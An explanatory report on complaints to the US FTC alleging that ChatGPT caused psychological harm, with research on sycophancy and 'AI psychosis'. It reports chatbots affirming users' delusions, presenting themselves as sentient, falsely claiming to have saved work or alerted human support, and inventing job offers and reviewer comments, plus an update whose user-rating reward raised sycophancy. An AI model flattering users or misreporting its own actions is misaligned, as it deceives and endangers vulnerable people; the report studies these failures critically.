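# Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission about ChatGPT and psychological harm

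## How did complaints about ChatGPT reach the FTC and then the public?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection and competition law. Anyone can send it a complaint about a product, and since at least January 2023 people have sent complaints about ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in November 2022. Most are about money or service, but a few allege that conversations with ChatGPT fed a delusion, manipulated the user emotionally or caused severe distress. Journalists have called such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. Several of the complainants asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI.

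The public knows about these complaints because three news outlets requested them in 2025. The complaints are unverified allegations, and some of the people who wrote them may have been unwell at the time.

### How the FTC collects complaints

The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* describes the commission as an independent law enforcement agency, founded in 1914, that promotes competition and protects consumers. The FTC can investigate a company and take it to court, but unlike a lawyer or an ombudsman, it does not act on behalf of the person who complains.

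A person can file a report on the FTC's ReportFraud website or by phoning its call center, and can give as much or as little detail as they like. People seem to have used both routes to complain about ChatGPT. Many of the complaints are in the first person, and some of these are long and laid out like legal filings, with headings and numbered demands. Others are short and in the third person. One from Utah, which appears in Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, includes the words "the consumer is reporting on behalf of her son" and reads like a call-taker's notes. If so, the wording is the call-taker's version of what the woman said.

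The reports go into Consumer Sentinel, a database that only law enforcement agencies can search. Sentinel collects reports from the FTC's own website and phone line and from other contributors, including other government agencies, companies and the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that handles customers' disputes with firms. A report in Sentinel may therefore have started as a complaint to one of these contributors rather than to the FTC. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* puts the number of contributors at nearly 180, and the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026) counts 70 data sources added in 2025.

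The FTC does not reply to each complaint. Juliana Henderson, an FTC spokesperson, said in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* that the agency uses the reports to "help target our investigatory resources" and to tell consumers about fraud trends. According to an FTC press release that Finextra republished, many of the agency's investigations start with such reports. Henderson did not say whether the FTC was using the AI complaints to investigate any particular service.

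This purpose explains why nobody checks the reports one by one. The FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025) states that its figures are based on unverified reports rather than a survey, and that the agency does not intervene in individual disputes. A cluster of similar reports gives an investigator a reason to look at a company, but proof has to come from evidence the investigator then collects.

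The number of reports would make it very hard to check each one anyway. Sentinel took in 6.47 million reports in 2024, including 2.6 million about fraud and 1.1 million about identity theft. The largest category, with 1.35 million reports, covered credit bureaus and the businesses that supply them with information. For 2025, the law firm Orrick's note on the agency's testimony, *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026), gives 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in reported losses.

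Gizmodo obtained 93 complaints about ChatGPT from a period of about a year, roughly one for every 70,000 reports that Sentinel received in 2024. None of the 29 main categories in the data book is for AI, so a reporter who wants chatbot complaints has to ask for them by company or keyword. The FTC deletes reports once they are more than five years old, so the earliest complaints about ChatGPT will start to leave the database in 2028.

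### Three releases

Consumer Sentinel is closed to the public, but the complaints in it are federal records. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can request a federal agency's records, and the agency must provide them unless an exemption applies.

The FTC withheld some material from reporters under two exemptions. Exemption 6 protects personal privacy, and the FTC uses it to remove names and contact details. The other, marked b(3):21(f), refers to a confidentiality provision of the FTC Act that covers, among other material, some complaints from foreign sources. In the file that the FTC (2025) released to FedScoop, this code replaces whole complaints in several places. Other text is missing because many lines run off the edge of the page.

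Redaction protects the complainants but prevents anyone outside the agency from contacting them. Gizmodo wrote that it could not verify the complaints for this reason. FedScoop had not verified its set of complaints either, and warned that the allegations might be unfounded or that the companies might not have caused the problems. OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo and declined to comment to FedScoop.

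Gizmodo, which had asked for a year of complaints about ChatGPT, published first, around August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5. FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, followed with complaints about several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Its file dates from September 2025 and includes a complaint about problems that began on 30 August. Caroline Haskins reported in Wired on the third release on 22 October 2025.

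The FTC's *Closed FOIA Requests* (2025), a log of requests that the agency has finished processing, lists Wired's request, from Haskins, as arriving on 14 August 2025. Haskins asked for all complaints "mentioning or regarding" ChatGPT, spelled as one word or two. The newest complaint that Wired received dates from 12 August, two days before the request arrived. Haskins sent a broader request on 19 August for complaints about chatbots, going back to September 2023.

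| | Gizmodo | FedScoop | Wired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Around August 2025 | September 2025 or soon after | 22 October 2025 |
| Subject of the records | ChatGPT | Several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Any mention of "ChatGPT" or "Chat GPT" |
| Period | About one year | Not stated; runs past 30 August 2025 | 25 January 2023 to 12 August 2025 |
| Complaints | 93 | About 200 | 200 |
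| Complaints of psychological harm | No total; eight complaints printed | No total; excerpts printed | Seven |

The figure of 200 may reflect a cap on the request, because some reporters ask for no more than 200 complaints. The FTC's *Closed FOIA Requests* (2026), a later edition of the log, lists several requests from Gizmodo's Matt Novak, on subjects such as a dog-boarding app and a health insurer, in which he asks for only the most recent complaints if there are more than 200. Gizmodo's 93 complaints are well below that limit, so they are probably all the FTC found.

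Wired's figure of 200 complaints could reflect a cap on how many were released, but the logged request doesn't set one, and the earliest complaint dates from within eight weeks of ChatGPT's launch. A cap that kept only the newest 200 would probably have excluded the early months.

Other people have asked for similar records. The BBC requested complaints about ChatGPT and Google's Gemini on 14 May 2024, according to Law Street Media's *Mid-Year Review*. Law Street Media's *Over 100 FOIA Requests to Federal Agencies* lists a 29 August 2025 request by Reece Rogers of Wired for chatbot complaints that mention suicide or self-harm. According to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, a law firm that had represented a bereaved mother against a chatbot company asked the FTC in January 2026 for its internal records on AI and harm to children. That request extended beyond consumer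 complaints to staff assessments and the agency's consultations with experts.

### Mostly billing, and seven complaints of severe harm

Most of the 200 complaints that Wired obtained concerned subscriptions, refunds, scams or poor answers. The other two releases include many similar complaints. In the FedScoop file, subscribers to the $20-a-month ChatGPT Plus plan complain that OpenAI advertised unlimited use and then locked them out after a set number of messages. One customer reports three charges of $55. Another could not cancel because the website did not recognize the account that the phone app was billing. In several complaints from August 2025, users object that OpenAI had withdrawn older models or moved them to a more expensive plan.

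Gizmodo's batch of complaints includes some from people who had trouble canceling and others from people cheated by fake ChatGPT sites. Two more are about bad household advice. One person's puppy fell ill after they followed ChatGPT's feeding instructions, and another person burned their skin while following its advice on cleaning a washing machine.

Some entries have almost nothing to do with the companies named. One complaint in the FedScoop file describes a fake job reviewing hotels, which the victim found through the messaging app Telegram. The only visible link to OpenAI is that the fraudsters put the company's name in their web address. FedScoop also found complaints about cryptocurrency services people had confused with xAI. A search by company name includes these complaints, so a company's total is not a count of its failings.

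Of the 200 complaints, Wired counted seven (3.5%) that alleged severe psychological harm. All seven date from March to August 2025, although the release covers more than two and a half years.

Two of the seven complaints probably came from the same person, which would leave six complainants. With the names removed, nobody outside the FTC can check. Because the numbers are so small, adding or dropping a single complaint changes the share by half a percentage point.

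The count also depends on what a reader considers severe psychological harm, and Gizmodo judged this differently from Wired. Its article announces seven complaints but prints eight, and the announced number makes its selection easy to confuse with Wired's seven. One of the eight, from February 2025, predates all of Wired's. In it, a self-described independent researcher reports that ChatGPT had "admitted" to being dangerous, but mentions no personal injury. Another is mainly about lost files and false promises of human help, though the writer, who was already ill, also alleges dangerous spikes in blood pressure and renewed trauma.

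Gizmodo and Wired both printed a complaint from North Carolina that accuses OpenAI of stealing the writer's "soulprint", but Gizmodo dates it to July 2025 and Wired to 29 April. The text mentions a subscription that began on 9 April and about 18 days of work, which fits Wired's date better, but the same person may have filed twice.

The count of seven also doesn't cover every complaint the FTC received, because Wired's set ends on 12 August 2025. The FedScoop file contains at least one later complaint of serious distress, from a user who blamed OpenAI's withdrawal of a model they had relied on for support.

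The three releases overlap, so adding them together to get nearly 500 complaints would count many twice and some three times. Most of Gizmodo's 93 ChatGPT complaints should be among Wired's 200, because the year they cover falls almost entirely within the period of Wired's request. The FedScoop file's ChatGPT complaints overlap with both sets, and the rest of the file is about other companies.

Some reports that repeat Wired's figures mistakenly treat the seven complaints as seven people. One complaint is probably a duplicate, and the person who complains isn't always the person allegedly harmed. A mother in Utah, for example, complained on behalf of her son. Other reports describe all 200 complaints as being about mental health, which overstates Wired's count almost thirtyfold.

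The 3.5% is the share of complaints in one release that a reporter judged to allege severe harm. It doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's users come to harm, since OpenAI claimed about 700 million weekly users at the time and very few people with any kind of problem write to the FTC.

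## What did the complainants say happened, and what did they ask for?

Some people who complained of psychological harm allege that ChatGPT reinforced a delusion. One alleges that it assured them for most of an hour that their perception of reality was sound, then retracted this. Others object that it simulated affection or falsely promised help. A later group complained that OpenAI had removed a version of ChatGPT they had come to rely on.

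Several complainants offered the FTC screenshots or chat logs. The released files contain only the complaints, so the public can read the users' descriptions of their conversations but not the chats. For the main complaints, Gizmodo gives the state, the month and usually an age range, and Wired gives the city.

### Delusions and fear

In March 2025 a woman in her fifties from Salt Lake City, Utah, told the FTC that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. He had been using her computer to talk to it.

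The mother's complaint is the only one of the main complaints that came from someone other than the person in crisis, so it doesn't depend on that person's memory. But she doesn't say whether she read the conversations herself or heard about them from her son.

A Virginia Beach resident in their early sixties complained in April 2025 that they had spent several weeks talking to ChatGPT about what they believed was "a real, unfolding spiritual and legal crisis" involving people in their life. The user said ChatGPT produced vivid stories about murder investigations, surveillance and assassination threats against the user, and gave them a part in "divine justice". They said they came to fear for their life, went more than 24 hours without sleep, withdrew from people close to them and began preparing a business based on a system that did not exist.

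The user had asked ChatGPT whether the stories were real. They report that it sometimes said yes and sometimes answered in poetic language that they took as confirmation. A plain yes would be a false statement about a threat to someone's life, while a poetic answer is more open to interpretation. We can't tell how often each occurred without the logs.

The "soulprint" complaint, from a North Carolina resident in their thirties, is mostly about intellectual property. The writer claims that they developed more than 240 "structures, systems, and concepts" in about 18 days on the platform, and that OpenAI stole and sold them all. They also believed that OpenAI had copied how they type and think, used this to update ChatGPT, and turned it against them. They end by pleading for help and saying they feel "very alone". Wired dates the complaint to 29 April 2025, which is more likely to be correct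 than Gizmodo's date.

The writer of a short complaint from Louisiana, dated July 2025, also alleges both delusion and theft. They say ChatGPT deliberately induced a delusion lasting weeks to extract information from them, some of it patented, but they don't describe the delusion. Several writers in FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), the file of FTC records behind its article, also believe that OpenAI took their ideas. One of them, a European, reports that three versions of ChatGPT "independently confirmed the theft".

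Two other complaints in that file are more alarming. One user alleges that ChatGPT threatened them in four escalating waves, with images of a noose, an electric chair and the user being killed, and that it named their infant grandsons without being told the names. This user had also gone to the FBI and the San Francisco District Attorney. A complainant in Taiwan alleges that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic jointly experimented on them, drew them into debt and helped them write a suicide note. The complainant treats the three companies' products as one system, so it is hard to tell which allegations are about which chatbot.

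### Reassurance given and withdrawn

The Seattle complaint describes a single conversation on 11 April 2025, in which a ChatGPT Plus subscriber in their thirties exchanged 71 rounds of messages with the chatbot in about 57 minutes. The user had asked it to confirm that they were mentally stable and in touch with reality. By their account, it repeatedly told them that they were not hallucinating, that its own earlier statements were true and that their reasoning was sound.

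Later in the same session, ChatGPT told the user that its earlier confirmations might have been hallucinations (false statements by a chatbot), and that it could not validate anything because it had no lasting memory. It also said that some of the insights it had confirmed were metaphor or emotion. The user reports derealization (a feeling that the world is not real) and a loss of trust in their own thinking.

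The user blames the reversal, but ChatGPT's later answers may well have been more accurate. ChatGPT had no way to check whether the user was hallucinating. If the account is right, its error was to give an assurance at the start that it could not support, and each further confirmation made the correction harder to accept.

ChatGPT may also have helped write this complaint. Its closing lines describe the statement as "admissible testimony from within the system itself" that the user's claim is valid.

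### Simulated intimacy

Two of the complaints Wired reported, about spiritual mentorship and emotional manipulation, came from Belle Glade, Florida, a town of only about 17,000 people. The same person probably filed both.

In a June 2025 complaint from Florida that Gizmodo printed, a person in their thirties alleges that ChatGPT simulated emotional intimacy, spiritual guidance and something like therapy over a long period, and drew them into a symbolic story that felt personal and real. They then realized that the system had generated all of it. They describe confusion and distress, and say they began to doubt their own perception, intuition and identity.

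The mistaken belief in this account was about the writer's relationship with ChatGPT, and nobody is hunted or spied on. The distress came when the belief ended. The writer mainly objects that ChatGPT never disclosed that it could not understand or feel anything, and that nobody warned them such conversations could be emotionally risky.

A user in the FedScoop file formed a bond with the chatbot between June and July 2025 and came to believe that OpenAI was secretly experimenting on them to test emotional bonding. They cite nearly 5,000 screenshots and 405 instances of harm, and describe "profound grief" over what they call memory resets. Another complainant, writing about several AI platforms, alleges four months of manipulation that began with false promises and "love bombing". They report a breakdown in front of their young children and a dependence they could not end.

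### False promises about the product

The most concrete complaint that Gizmodo printed is from Pennsylvania, dated April 2025. The writer was a paying user in their thirties with chronic illness and dangerously high blood pressure. Between 3 and 5 April, they spent many hours writing with ChatGPT about their health and past trauma, and they asked it to compile and save the work. ChatGPT replied that it had saved everything, that it had alerted human support and was contacting them every hour, and that the user could rest because help was coming.

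The user alleges that none of this was true. When they asked for the work back, they received mostly blank documents, fragments and rewritten passages. They told ChatGPT that their blood pressure was spiking while they waited and that the situation was repeating past abuse, but they claim it kept stalling.

The false promises described in the complaint are easy to believe because ChatGPT made similar false claims in a better-documented case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the full record of a conversation of more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman who had come to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. The claims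 were so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. The Brooks record can't confirm what the Pennsylvania user lost or how ill they became.

According to another complaint in the FedScoop file, ChatGPT falsely told a man with a background in industrial control systems that hiring teams had noticed him, and kept up the false promise for three months from May 2025. It invented status updates and reviewers' comments, and in July it produced two fake job offers with salaries of $96,500 and $122,000. It also encouraged him to show the offer letters to his wife. Other companies' chatbots drew similar complaints. One user says xAI's Grok falsely claimed to have reported 16 crashes to the company.

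Many complainants treat ChatGPT's later admissions as their best evidence. The Pennsylvania user reports that it admitted misleading them because its programming put the brand before customers. The user who suspected an experiment writes that it admitted having a monitoring team. Someone building a lottery product claims more than $173,000 in penalties that ChatGPT had "acknowledged". A bereaved parent complained that, in a conversation after their son's funeral, ChatGPT admitted to joking about sexually assaulting a child.

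Such a confession can be upsetting whether or not it is true, and the parent deleted the app immediately. But the confession is very weak evidence of how OpenAI designed the product, because a chatbot that can invent a call to human support can just as easily invent a motive for it.

### The loss of GPT-4o

Many people's ChatGPT conversations ran on GPT-4o until OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, noted at the time that there was "no deprecation period at all" and that once a consumer account received GPT-5, it lost the older models. After protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying users, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

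Five of the complaints about this removal in the FedScoop file allege psychological harm. The writers all live outside the United States, one each in Singapore, China and Taiwan, and two in countries they don't name. They report loss and anxiety, and all describe the model as a companion, partner or collaborator that OpenAI took away.

The most serious account comes from a free user who had used GPT-4o since February 2025, partly for rehabilitation under a psychologist's guidance. They report that in the days after the removal, they shook uncontrollably and could eat only soup, and their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. FedScoop printed two separate excerpts from this complaint, and readers could easily mistake them for accounts from two people.

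The five complaints follow a shared template, with nearly the same headings, legal references and demands. One writer left the placeholder "(Country)" unfilled, and the user in Singapore gives a start date of 29 February 2025, which did not exist. One complaint includes a link with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, so someone probably used the chatbot to research the complaint. The stock phrases about anxiety and "attachment disruption" are therefore weak evidence of how any one writer felt. The details that differ are more informative, such as the psychiatrist's change of medication or the Singapore user's estimate that rewriting 378 prompts would take 250 hours.

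The template probably came out of a wider campaign called Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), an analysis of 1,482 posts from the campaign, found emotional attachment to the model in 402 of them, or 27%. In other posts, users described the removal as a business problem because they had spent months fitting the model into their work. In a larger analysis, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 15% of the posts that could be classified were about OpenAI's response to the controversy and users' trust in the company. Notice periods and replacement options were another theme. The FTC complaints combine all of these grievances, listing lost hours and dollars alongside the psychological harm.

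Some users were still attached to GPT-4o months later, and Fortune (2026) reported in February that a small group was begging Altman not to retire it. On a podcast that users had flooded with messages about the model, Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept".

### Trying to reach OpenAI

Some people turned to the FTC because they could not reach OpenAI. The mother in Utah had looked for a phone number and found none. The Virginia Beach user asked for immediate contact with a human representative of the company and wanted the FTC to pass the case to OpenAI's safety leadership.

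Many complaints in the FedScoop file describe customer support that seemed automated. A cancer patient in chemotherapy reports that OpenAI's system repeatedly said it had passed their case to a human specialist, who never wrote. One reply was signed with the patient's own first name. A subscriber to the $200-a-month Pro plan counted more than 50 promises that a supervisor would follow up. A 16-year-old whose account OpenAI suspended after a hack complained of automated answers while the monthly charges continued. These disputes are about service and billing, but someone in a mental health crisis would have had to use the same support system.

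OpenAI told Wired that it closely monitors emails to its support team, and that trained human staff look for signs of sensitive cases and escalate them when necessary. Monitoring email would not have helped a person who was looking for a phone number. It also did not work well for Brooks, who wrote to support repeatedly, described the psychological harm and included excerpts from his chats. Nolan reports that, according to Adler, most of the replies were generic or misdirected and offered advice on personalization settings.

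### What they wanted

| Complaint | What the writer asked for |
|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, March 2025 | Help in stopping ChatGPT's advice to her son |
| Seattle, April 2025 | No specific action |
| Pennsylvania, April 2025 | An investigation of false assurances about saved files and human help, and of deception of users in distress |
| Virginia Beach, April 2025 | An investigation of the chat logs, contact with a human at OpenAI, a written acknowledgment of harm, and compensation |
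| North Carolina, April or July 2025 | Immediate injunctions, and the return of money and intellectual property |
| Belle Glade, June 2025 | An investigation, warnings about psychological risks, limits on emotionally immersive AI, and enforcement |
| Louisiana, July 2025 | No specific action |
| Removal of GPT-4o (the five similar complaints), August 2025 | An investigation, at least 30 days' notice before OpenAI removes a core model, and a transition of at least 12 months; some also wanted an apology |

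Only the Virginia Beach and North Carolina complainants in this table sought money. The Virginia Beach user named no sum, but listed lost time, lost sleep, damaged relationships and fear for their life. The Belle Glade user had drafted a legal demand letter alleging that OpenAI had negligently caused them emotional distress, but in the complaint they asked for protections for other users.

Some of the requests conflict. The Belle Glade user wanted limits on the kind of warmth that several GPT-4o users missed. One of those GPT-4o users complained that GPT-5 had "significantly degraded in empathy". A notice period would have helped people whose therapy or work depended on the older model, but not people whom that model had frightened or misled.

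One Pro subscriber complained that OpenAI advertised safety as a feature, yet its "mechanical hotline scripts" had made their distress worse. The Belle Glade user had wanted a warning before becoming attached, which differs from a stock referral to a crisis line mid-conversation.

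## Do the complaints show that ChatGPT caused the harm?

No, the complaints show only that some people believed ChatGPT had harmed them or a relative, and that they cared enough to tell a federal agency. To know whether ChatGPT was the cause, an investigator would have to work out what would have happened to the same person without it. The redacted complaints don't include the chat logs and medical histories that would help.

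The people who complain are also an unrepresentative sample of users. Someone who still believes a delusion has little reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with them, unless the delusion is about OpenAI.

Studies of patients, chat logs and the models themselves provide some of the evidence that the complaints lack. They make it plausible that ChatGPT worsened some people's delusions, but the evidence that it can make a healthy person psychotic is much weaker.

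### What "AI psychosis" could mean

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations, disorganized speech and delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps despite clear evidence against them. Press reports of "AI psychosis" are mostly about delusions, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, uses "AI-associated psychosis" for symptoms that began or got worse while the person was using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused them.

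ChatGPT might have caused psychosis, worsened existing psychosis, or distressed someone who was never psychotic. The Utah mother's complaint seems closest to worsening, because her son already had prescribed medication, though she doesn't say what it was for. The Virginia Beach account could describe either new or existing psychosis. The Seattle and Pennsylvania users mainly describe distress.

Distress is the easiest of these to accept, because people can reliably report their own panic or grief without a diagnosis. If ChatGPT told a sick user for hours that human help was coming, the chat log would be enough to confirm the false promise, and that promise would largely explain the user's distress.

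### Did the chatbot start the psychosis or feed it?

Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Wired that chatbots reinforce delusions or disorganized thoughts that a person already has in some form. On this view, ChatGPT can worsen psychosis but doesn't start it.

Hospital records mostly support Girgis's view. Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They classified 28 as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in six, the delusion was about the chatbot. The other four were in the two remaining categories, so at most four had new symptoms set off by a chatbot.

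But 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with about eight of another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using it. Psychosis often develops gradually, and Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. So a chatbot could worsen a psychosis that had already begun, and the patient and their family might later remember it as starting with the chatbot.

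The Vanderbilt researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it seems, because the months after the release make up about 57% of the study period and far more people were using chatbots by then. "ChatGPT" was the matching search term in only 53.6% of the cases, according to *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study. The researchers worked at a single center and used a rating system that had not been clinically validated.

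A Danish group led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the group found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was delusions, which affected 11 patients. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

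Østergaard thinks these 38 cases are "the tip of the iceberg", because clinicians had not routinely asked patients about chatbots. The group says the study doesn't prove causation. The number of notes mentioning harmful use rose over time, but Østergaard thinks this is partly because staff became more aware of the technology.

Some psychiatrists have seen very little of the problem. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came, according to Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). This is compatible with the Vanderbilt study, which found only 28 cases in more than three years, so most clinicians there probably never saw one.

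The best evidence that a chatbot can start a psychosis comes from individual cases. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and then for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from US tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT consistently affirmed these beliefs. He recovered after a hospital stay, and seven months later he was free of symptoms and working full-time.

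In another case, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, treated a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the chatbot had told her "You're not crazy" and said she was "at the edge of something". She was also bereaved and had hardly slept for days, and either could have contributed.

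These cases suggest that people without a known illness can also be at risk, but the same people might have become ill anyway. A first manic episode often comes in a person's twenties, and writing to a chatbot for hours may be an early symptom of mania. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a third case, in which the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors but not the primary cause.

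### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

The usual explanation starts with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. *Chatbots and delusions* describes a mechanism that Østergaard had proposed. A user prone to psychosis mentions a slightly odd or improbable idea, and the chatbot supports it. The user comes back with a bolder version. The chatbot's earlier agreement is now part of the conversation it is continuing, so it is more likely to agree again. As this repeats, the user may come to trust the chatbot more than the people who disagree with it.

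Moore and colleagues looked for this pattern in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers used another language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient.

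Conversations also tended to last more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to send them.

The logs are much better evidence of what chatbots said than the FTC complaints are, but they are no more representative. Many of the 19 participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show how often sycophantic conversations end in harm.

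Experiments more firmly support the claim that long conversations make chatbots behave worse. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had newer models write the next reply in 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. Longer histories also made delusional replies more common, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the same behavior the earlier replies contained.

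A model's agreement with the user's premises seems to matter more than its warmth. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated distressed users with and without a delusion. Models recognized the distress about equally well in both cases, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct the user to help when the distress came with a delusion. This failure was linked to how far the model had accepted the user's beliefs rather than how much it had comforted the user.

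The user's growing trust is the part of the mechanism with the least evidence. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) tested several models with a simulated user who gradually became psychotic. It attributes the harm to repeated agreement, which built trust between the user and the chatbot over a long conversation. But because the user was simulated, the study can't show how a real person's trust would change.

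### The April 2025 update

OpenAI has admitted that the version of GPT-4o it released on 24 and 25 April 2025 was too sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company concluded that the model was validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

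OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks that because users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

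It is tempting to blame this update for the complaints, since so many of them date from that spring, but most of the dates don't fit:

| Complaint | What the user describes | Did it overlap with the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City | A complaint filed in March | No |
| Pennsylvania | Conversations from 3 to 5 April | No |
| Seattle | One conversation on 11 April | No |
| Virginia Beach | Several weeks of conversations before an April complaint | At most the last few days |
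| North Carolina | About 18 days from 9 April | Probably the last two or three days |
| Belle Glade and Louisiana | Complaints filed in June and July | Unclear, but the update was long gone when they complained |

The update may have made things worse for the North Carolina user, but it can't explain what happened in Salt Lake City, Pennsylvania or Seattle. Ordinary GPT-4o is a more likely explanation. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in the model "for a while", and it had already released several other updates to the model's personality and helpfulness.

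The *DelusionEval* tests suggest the same thing. GPT-4o showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion or presenting itself as sentient, in 50.3% of its replies to the old conversations, compared with 32.3% for the earlier GPT-4 Turbo. But Moore and colleagues almost certainly tested a different version of GPT-4o from the April update, because OpenAI had withdrawn that update from ChatGPT more than a year before they published.

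### Half a million users and seven complaints

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Sam Altman had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, as Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, notes. The multiplication is simple:

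0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* gives the same total. Wired counted seven complaints of severe psychological harm in a release covering about two and a half years, which is one complaint for every 80,000 users flagged in a single week.

Neither number measures harm caused by ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate includes people who show possible signs of illness, whatever the cause. People with psychosis use ChatGPT too, so the estimate would be well above zero even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone's mental health.

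Many of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If its system wrongly flagged only one user in 2,000, that would be 400,000 people a week, or most of the total. The system also misses some people who are ill, and OpenAI doesn't say how many.

The seven complaints are a poor measure of how often ChatGPT causes harm. Few people with any kind of problem write to the FTC, and some of those who did may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

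A better estimate would need a comparison, which a single weekly percentage doesn't provide. For example, OpenAI could check whether signs of psychosis became more common among the same users after it changed models.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI published the 0.07% estimate alongside a GPT-5 update developed with more than 170 clinicians. The company trained the model to recognize distress, avoid affirming beliefs with no basis in reality, and guide people toward professional care. OpenAI also began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

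The reported results vary a lot with the test. For conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, OpenAI estimated that responses that fell short of its standards had dropped by 65% in real use. Clinicians who reviewed difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version of GPT-5 from 15 August.

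The 27% score means that a newer model than the one most complainants had used was still failing badly on OpenAI's hardest cases. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which responses were desirable, so even a score near 100% would depend on whose judgment OpenAI used.

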